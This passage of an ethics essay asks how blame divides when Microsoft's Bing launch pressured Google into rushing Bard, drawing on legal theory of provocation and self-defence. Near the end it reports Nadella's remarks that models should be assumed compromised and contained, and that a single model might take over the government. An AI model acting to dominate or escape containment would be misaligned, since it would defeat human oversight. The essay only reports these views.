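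Google can argue more modestly that someone who does wrong under pressure may deserve less blame than someone who does the same thing for no reason, even when the pressure isn't enough for a legal defence. If waiting would have cost Google a lot, that counts a little in its favour. It counts less for a company that could easily afford the loss than for one close to bankruptcy.

### Whether blame is a fixed sum

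Blaming Google need not reduce Microsoft's share of the blame, and a critic who stresses Microsoft's provocation need not be excusing Google. People often speak of "shifting the blame", as if one party could be rid of it only by passing it to another, but Microsoft and Google can both be to blame without either one's blame reducing the other's.

Compensation does work roughly like this. If a chatbot released in a hurry does $10 million of damage, the people harmed should receive $10 million in total, however many firms were at fault. A court may order either firm to pay the whole amount, but the victims can't collect it twice, so each dollar one firm pays them reduces what the other owes them by a dollar.

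But each person's blame doesn't shrink when more people take part in a wrong. Each of the three salesmen in the earlier example is fully to blame for his own lie, and a gang leader can't make his members less guilty of a murder by recruiting more of them.

The two Pennsylvania courts disagreed about Root's guilt but agreed that one person's responsibility needn't cancel another's. The trial judge told the jury that Hall was as responsible as Root for the consequences of the race, but that this didn't excuse Root. The Superior Court of Pennsylvania approved this instruction and overruled an earlier decision that assumed a death could have only one legal cause. The Supreme Court of Pennsylvania cleared Root but accepted that a death can have several direct causes. It gave the example of a criminal who uses an innocent person as a shield. If a policeman shoots at the criminal and kills the hostage,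 both men's acts directly cause the death.

The pressure on Google explains why it seems less to blame if Microsoft deliberately pushed it than if it hurried for no reason. This difference is a better argument for the fixed sum, because some of the blame appears to have moved to Microsoft, but the explanation doesn't require any such transfer. Suppose a recession had threatened Google with exactly the same losses, and Google had cut the same tests in response. Its managers would have faced an equally hard choice, and the people at risk would have had the same complaint against them. Google should therefore get the same allowance in both cases, even though nobody in the recession case could take on the rest of the blame. If Microsoft caused the pressure, its blame is in addition to Google's.

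Blame still has a limit, though Google's haste had many contributors, including OpenAI, investors and journalists who mocked Google for being slow. Contributors can each answer in full for their own part without all being equally to blame. Dressler (1985), in *Reassessing the Theoretical Underpinnings of Accomplice Liability*, suggests deciding an accomplice's liability and punishment by whether he took a substantial part, had control, or caused the crime. The Superior Court likewise said that an act which contributes only slightly to a death isn't a legal cause of it. Under these tests, the journalists would have little or nothing to answer for, and Nadella's taunt would probably count for no more than their articles did.

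The launch itself may have mattered more. Suppose again that it led Google to open Bard two months earlier and skip necessary tests. Google would be to blame for releasing a poorly tested product, though slightly less so because of the pressure it was under. Microsoft would be to blame for pressing Google to hurry, to the extent that it could foresee the result and lacked a good enough reason. Because Google was free to refuse, Microsoft wouldn't be responsible for the early release itself. But its pressure would still have contributed to the harm, and the people Bard misled could reasonably complain about both companies.

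## Whether a firm that provoked a race can plead the race as an excuse

Developers who release a system early often say they had to keep up because their rivals would not have waited. Sam Schillace used similar reasoning in a March 2023 email inside Microsoft, though he was urging colleagues on, not defending the company to outsiders. Any firm in Microsoft's position could offer this excuse publicly, but it sounds odd from a firm that boasted of making its rival move.

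A firm can plead the race in two ways. It may claim a justification, for instance that the public was better off because a more careless rival would otherwise have taken the market. That claim is weaker if the firm provoked the rival, because provocation is likely to make the rival even more careless. Or the firm may admit that it released too early but ask for some allowance because it would have lost too much by waiting.

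If Microsoft used either form of the plea for the new Bing, it would not be contrived, because Google had not yet responded to the launch. In February 2023 Microsoft could point only to a race that was already under way. The difficulty arises when a provoker rushes out its next product and blames the speed of the rival it provoked. For example, a firm might goad a rival in February 2023 and then, in February 2024, cut short the tests on a new chatbot because the rival is moving fast.

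### Provoking an attack and then claiming self-defence

Criminal law faces a similar problem when someone picks a fight and then claims self-defense. The legal theorist Kimberly Ferzan explains in *Provocateurs* (2013) that someone who intentionally provokes a deadly fight may not use deadly force to defend himself. Legislatures disagree about how far to extend the rule beyond such cases.

The Model Penal Code, a template for American state laws, has a narrow rule on provoked attacks. Under the provision Ferzan cites, a person loses the right to use deadly force if he provoked the attack in the same encounter with the purpose of causing death or serious injury. A man who insults a stranger for fun and is then attacked with a knife keeps his right to self-defence, because he never meant to kill or seriously injure anyone. The hired gunman in the Western *Shane* loses that right, because he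 insults the South to make a homesteader draw a gun, so that shooting the homesteader will look justified to the witnesses.

Most states take the defence away from more people. According to Ferzan, they require only that the provoker intended to cause bodily injury, and they don't limit the rule to a single encounter. Robinson (1985) surveyed the statutes in *Causing the Conditions of One's Own Defense* and found that some did not mention fault at all. He imagines a homeowner whose choice of paint so upsets a neighbour that the neighbour attacks him. Read literally, these statutes would deny the homeowner self-defence, although Robinson found that courts seemed to apply them only to people who were somewhat at fault. Under Texas law, words alone never justified a violent response, yet a person whose words provoked one lost the right to self-defence.

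Under a rule like the Model Penal Code's, Microsoft could still plead the race as an excuse. Nothing suggests that Nadella teased Google to create a pretext for rushing a later product, and a release a year afterwards would hardly be part of the same encounter. Under a rule like the broadest statutes, any company whose product alarmed a competitor would lose the excuse, however carefully it had tested the product. To find a sensible rule between these extremes, we need to know why someone who provokes another should lose a defence.

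### Ferzan and Hecht on why provokers lose the right

Ferzan borrows an example from a judge in Washington State. A white supremacist shouts racial insults at the funeral of a Black civil rights leader. When the mourners rush at him, he pulls out a gun and kills several of them. The mourners are wrong to attack a man who has only spoken, but he also seems wrong to shoot them.

The usual explanation of why an aggressor may not fight back doesn't cover this case. On that explanation, he loses the right to defend himself because his own attack made it permissible for the victim to use force against him. The insults at the funeral didn't make it permissible for the mourners to use force, so the man must have lost his right to defend himself in some other way.

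Ferzan argues that provocateurs lose the right to defend themselves because "they start the fight". A provocateur knowingly risks an attack without justification or excuse, so he can't complain when it comes, even if he didn't want it. But a person who uses a racial slur without knowing what it means keeps all his rights, and a provocateur who expected a punch may still defend himself against a knife.

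The philosopher Lisa Hecht replies that we don't need separate explanations for aggressors and provocateurs, and that having two leads to strange results. Suppose that one man throws a punch and another insults somebody's mother, knowing that her son will try to kill him for it. If the victim of the punch responds with deadly force, the puncher may defend himself, because killing is out of proportion to a punch. On Ferzan's account, the man who gave the insult may not defend himself, because he foresaw a deadly response. He therefore has less protection than the puncher even though he did less wrong. His protection also depends on how well he predicts the response, since he loses little of it if he gives a vile insult expecting only a shove.

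Hecht thinks aggressors and provocateurs both lose rights because they are responsible for an unjust threat. She compares the provocateur to a man who keeps pouring drinks for a friend with a violent temper. If the drunken friend then threatens a bystander, the man who poured the drinks is partly responsible. In the same way, a provocateur is partly responsible for the threat to himself, so he loses part of his right to self-defence. The man at the funeral would be allowed to use some force to protect himself, but not to kill.

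Hecht adapts an idea from the philosopher Peter Vallentyne to measure the provocateur's share of responsibility. If a mild threat raises the chance that a woman will hand over her wallet from zero to 20%, and she does hand it over, the person who made the threat is responsible for 20% of the result. In the earlier invented example, the evidence favoured the version in which ChatGPT alone gave Google a 45% chance of rushing and the Bing launch raised it to 60%. If Microsoft later used Google's haste as an excuse, it would lose about 15% of whatever allowance it could otherwise claim. Hecht only sketches this method, and the percentages are too neat to take literally, but it is plausible that a firm that added little to a race should lose little of its excuse.

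Ferzan's account could be harsher. Microsoft could have read in The New York Times that Google was accepting more risk, so it could foresee some carelessness. If it had no good reason to add to the pressure, it could not plead the race as an excuse for the kind of haste it foresaw, however little it had contributed.

Both accounts were developed for fights, in which the provocateur hits back at the person who attacked him, but a rushed chatbot endangers people who attacked nobody. Even an innocent victim usually may not injure a bystander to save himself, and injuring one to protect a firm's revenue is even harder to justify. The race is therefore a weak excuse for every firm in it, including those that provoked nobody. It is weaker for a firm that provoked the race, mainly because pressure the firm helped create is a poor reason to sympathize with it.

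### Denying the plea, or allowing it and blaming the provocation

According to Christopher's *Exculpation as Inculpation* (2017), criminal law mostly denies a contrived defence, on the principle that people who contrive one have "unclean hands". Most theorists would instead allow the defence but punish the person for contriving it.

Robinson is one of those theorists, and his example of a forest fire shows the appeal of the idea. A camper's faulty exhaust starts the fire, and he burns a strip of land to stop it from spreading. Several states would have denied him a defence for burning the strip, even though that was the best thing he could do. Under Robinson's proposal, which Ferzan quotes, the camper has a defence for burning the strip but is still responsible for having made it necessary. If he was merely careless about the exhaust, he is guilty only of a crime of carelessness.

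The proposal works less well when someone provokes an attack in order to kill the attacker. It implies that the killer is justified in shooting, yet guilty of murder because of what he did beforehand. Ferzan thinks it makes more sense to say that he may not shoot. Larry Alexander disagrees. He thinks the provocateur becomes blameworthy when he takes the risk, but may still defend himself later because the attacker is more to blame. A passer-by could rightly protect the provocateur, so Alexander sees no reason why the provocateur may not protect himself.

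Christopher finds a puzzle in the theorists' approach. Taunting someone can be lawful, and so can killing in self-defence, so it is hard to explain why a person who does both, intending to stay within the law throughout, is guilty of a crime. He thinks he can solve the puzzle, but he still rejects the approach because it lets contrivers escape liability for a wide variety of offences. He prefers to deny them the defence.

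The two treatments can lead to very different verdicts on the firm that provoked its rival in 2023 and rushed a chatbot in 2024. Suppose the early release exposes outsiders to harm worth $50 million on average, and the firm had no good reason for the provocation. Suppose also, generously, that the pressure in 2024 would completely excuse a firm that hadn't provoked anyone. The table shows how much risk the firm answers for.

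| What the firm could foresee in 2023 | What happened by 2024 | Deny the plea | Allow it and blame the provocation |
|---|---|---|---|
| It would certainly end up rushing | It rushed | $50 million | $50 million |
| A 10% chance that it would end up rushing | It rushed | $50 million | $5 million |
| No chance of a race | It rushed | $50 million | 0 |
| A 10% chance that it would end up rushing | The rival ignored it, and it did not rush | 0 | $5 million |

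The two treatments give the same verdict on a firm that planned the whole sequence, but different verdicts on one that took a modest risk in 2023 and was unlucky. Denying the plea means judging that firm's 2024 release as if nobody had put pressure on it. The other treatment means judging the risk it took in 2023, when it had a 90% chance of never having to rush.

If the firm couldn't have foreseen a race, denying its plea seems unfair for the same reason as in the case of the homeowner with the unpopular paint. Ferzan avoids this result by requiring the provoker to know about the risk. When the rival ignores the provocation, there is no plea to deny, but a critic may still blame the firm for the risk it took. The last column follows Alexander, who judges the provocation by what the firm risked. Robinson links blame to the later conduct, so he would probably find nothing to punish in the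 last row.

The best reason for allowing a contrived plea is that the later act is sometimes necessary, as it was in the forest. Releasing a rushed chatbot is hardly ever necessary, because the firm can finish its tests and lose some money. It also has a year to change course, while a man facing a knife may have a second. The firm should therefore get no allowance for pressure that it knowingly and unjustifiably created. It can still plead the pressure that came from other firms, though that may not excuse it.

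A critic who rejects the plea must not count the same harm twice. If the firm is held fully responsible for its own release in 2024, the danger from that release can't also be a reason to blame it for the provocation in 2023. Any haste that the provocation caused at the rival can be counted separately, because it endangered other people through another product.

On this view, provoking Google would weaken Microsoft's excuse only slightly, because most of the pressure on Microsoft came from other firms. The bigger problem for its excuse is that Microsoft could have waited without serious harm to itself.

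### When provoking is no fault

Under Ferzan's account, a person who had a good reason to risk an attack keeps the right to self-defense. A woman whom a bully has threatened to shoot if she leaves her house may still go out, and may defend herself if he attacks. If she lost that right because she could foresee the attack, the bully could restrict her freedom just by threatening her.

Political protest is a harder case, because protesters may gain from the violence against them. In 1930 the colonial police in India beat nonviolent marchers at Dharasana, and a newspaper report of the beatings helped turn world opinion against British rule. The political theorist Michael Gross calls a nonviolent protest a provocation if its organisers could reasonably foresee a violent response. Kaplan objects in *Nonviolent Protesters and Provocations to Violence* that this definition would also cover a student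 who goes to school despite a bully's threats. He prefers to reserve "provocateur" for people who knowingly create an *unjustified* risk of violence.

In Kaplan's view, protesters can justify the risk if the injustice they oppose is serious enough and the likely benefits outweigh the likely harms. Organisers must also tell the marchers about the danger and may not force anyone to take part. The police can respond by arresting the marchers peacefully, waiting for them to leave or giving way. If they choose to beat the marchers, they are to blame for the beatings, and this can be true even if the organisers hoped for a violent response.

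Kaplan compares such protests to an undercover officer who poses as a drug dealer and gives buyers a chance to do what they were already trying to do. It would be unfair, by contrast, to offer a poor or mentally ill person a large sum to commit a crime he would never otherwise have considered. Google in February 2023 was somewhat like the drug buyer, since it had already loosened its reviews and announced a chatbot. Microsoft gave Google another reason to hurry, but Google had not been determined to wait.

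The comparison with protesters also helps Microsoft because Google could respond to the new Bing with a careful product, just as the police could respond to the marchers with peaceful arrests. A challenger does nothing wrong by provoking a rival if it leaves the rival a safe way to respond and has good reason to expect the rival to take it. If a race follows anyway, the challenger can plead the pressure of that race as an excuse on the same terms as anyone else.

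But the marchers at Dharasana risked their own bodies for their country's freedom. Microsoft wanted a larger share of a profitable market, and most of the people whom a careless Google chatbot might harm had not agreed to the risk. The comparison therefore helps Microsoft only if that risk was small.

A firm also can't justify provoking a rival by claiming it wanted to expose the rival's low standards. Ferzan discusses the film *Death Wish*, in which Charles Bronson's character poses as an easy victim so he can shoot the muggers who attack him. She objects that he has made himself police, judge and executioner in a country that already has officials to do those jobs. Similarly, a company that goaded a competitor into a dangerous release to prove the competitor was careless would be acting as a regulator without the authority to do so, and it would be putting the public at risk to run its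 test.

### What a provoker owes afterwards

In Shakespeare's *Othello*, Iago lies to Othello about his wife, Desdemona, and Othello kills her. Ferzan says Iago would have had a duty to stop Othello if he could, even at some sacrifice to himself. Anyone who wrongly creates a danger to others must try to remove it. The people exposed to a rushed chatbot are in Desdemona's position, so a firm that wrongly provoked the rush owes them some protection.

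Apologising or dropping out may not be enough. In many American states, a person who started a fight can regain the right to self-defence if he stops and makes this clear to his opponent. Robinson found that most of these states never restore the right to someone who provoked the attack to create an excuse. Ferzan adds that a provocation is harder to undo than an attack, which the aggressor can simply stop, because an apology may not calm the person who was provoked. The Model Penal Code has a stricter rule for people who withdraw from a conspiracy, who must also prevent the others from succeeding.

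If Microsoft had changed its mind in March 2023, withdrawing the new Bing would have done little to reassure Google, because ChatGPT would still have been available. Microsoft could have done more good by slowing down publicly and sharing what it had learned from Sydney with every developer about to put a chatbot into a search engine.

None of this would require Microsoft to give back the users it had won, because its duty was to protect the public, not to compensate Google. The extent of that duty also depends on how much danger Microsoft caused, which was probably not much, given the evidence about Google's decisions. On Young's argument, every large developer already has a duty to help make the race safer, and provoking the race adds modestly to that duty.

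### Standing to criticise the race

If a firm provokes a race and later complains about it, others may reply that it is in no position to complain. The philosopher G. A. Cohen examined this kind of reply in "Casting the First Stone" (2006). One of his main examples was an Israeli ambassador who condemned Palestinian terrorism. Cohen asked whether the ambassador was entitled to condemn it, rather than whether terrorism was wrong.

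Cohen described two ways to challenge a critic's standing. One can reply that the critic has done the same thing or worse, or that he shares responsibility for the very act he condemns. Neither reply shows that the criticism is false. If a man who sold his neighbour cigarettes for years tells him that smoking is bad for his lungs, the neighbour may be annoyed, but the warning is still true.

If Microsoft condemned Google for rushing Bard, Google could reply that Microsoft had hurried out its own chatbot and had publicly hoped for a response. But someone whom Bard misled could still blame Google. Microsoft could also still report Bard's mistakes, because publishing evidence requires less standing than passing judgement. Kaplan argues that even protesters who wrongly provoked the police may publicise the violence that followed, because the police have no right to keep it hidden.

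Nadella has criticised the leading AI developers several times since. In June 2026 he told The Wall Street Journal that the public would not tolerate a few companies "doing all of the learning for the world". He also objected to companies that predict mass unemployment, warn that their technology could be a weapon and then demand huge amounts of power for data centres. *Satya Nadella helped usher in the AI boom*, Mint's republished version of the interview, presents him as joining an effort to challenge OpenAI and Anthropic with cheaper models. The same month he warned that AI dominance could "hollow out entire industries" (Moore, *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella warns AI dominance could 'hollow out entire industries'*, 2026). He also said that AI companies had to earn "social permission" from the public (Revell, *Microsoft CEO has a warning about the AI race*, 2026).

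These complaints were mostly about who profits from AI and how its makers talk, and much less about speed, so Nadella's boast about Google does little to undermine them. He had also argued for a more evenly shared search market in February 2023. Cohen's second challenge does apply to the complaint about concentration, because Microsoft's money helped to build OpenAI, one of the companies Nadella was criticising. Nadella also had a commercial reason to criticise OpenAI, which is a reason to check his argument but doesn't remove his standing to make it.

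In September, Nadella spoke more directly about haste. Free Press Journal's *If The AI We Build Is Not Helping Humanity & Under Human* reports that he responded to Amodei's call for a slowdown by backing deliberate pacing and stronger safeguards. Deccan Chronicle's *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella Backs AI Evaluators Amid ‘Slowdown’ Debate* (2026) reports that he also supported the use of evaluators. He can support such a proposal even if people who remember "A race starts today" find it hard to take, because a person needs standing mainly to blame others. A provoker who helps slow a race is doing part of what he owes, and keeping quiet out of embarrassment would make nobody safer.

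Critics can also regain some standing by admitting their own part. "I think we are way too self-obsessed as an industry," Nadella said in an interview quoted in Windows Central's *I think we are way too self-obsessed*. He included himself, which makes the criticism easier to accept. But he admitted only to losing touch with what ordinary people need, which a company can do without rushing a product.

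On 10 October Nadella published a post on X about the risks of advanced models. "We must assume a model is compromised and contain it from the start," he wrote, as quoted in The Vanguard USA's *Nadella says AI models need an emergency brake*. He called for an authorised person to be able to stop a model mid-task, and for independent audits and prompt disclosure of incidents. These measures would help protect people endangered by a hurried release. But Nadella was giving his personal view and announced no Microsoft policy. A company gives up much less by recommending safeguards to the whole industry than by adopting them before its competitors do.

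In November, Nadella spoke again to Nilay Patel, the journalist to whom he had made the remark about dancing. According to Infobae's *Satya Nadella advirtió que un solo modelo de IA podría dominar la* (2026), this time he refused to treat the contest as a fight between technology companies. He warned that a single model could come to dominate the economy and even take over the government, and he thought it strange to care which company would next add a trillion dollars to its value. He proposed having as many models as there are companies, which matched the products Microsoft was presenting at its conference that week.

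Nadella may have changed his mind about rivalry since 2023, and he is entitled to. Google, and anyone else who remembers the Bing launch, would take his calls for caution more seriously if he also said whether Microsoft was cautious enough at the time.
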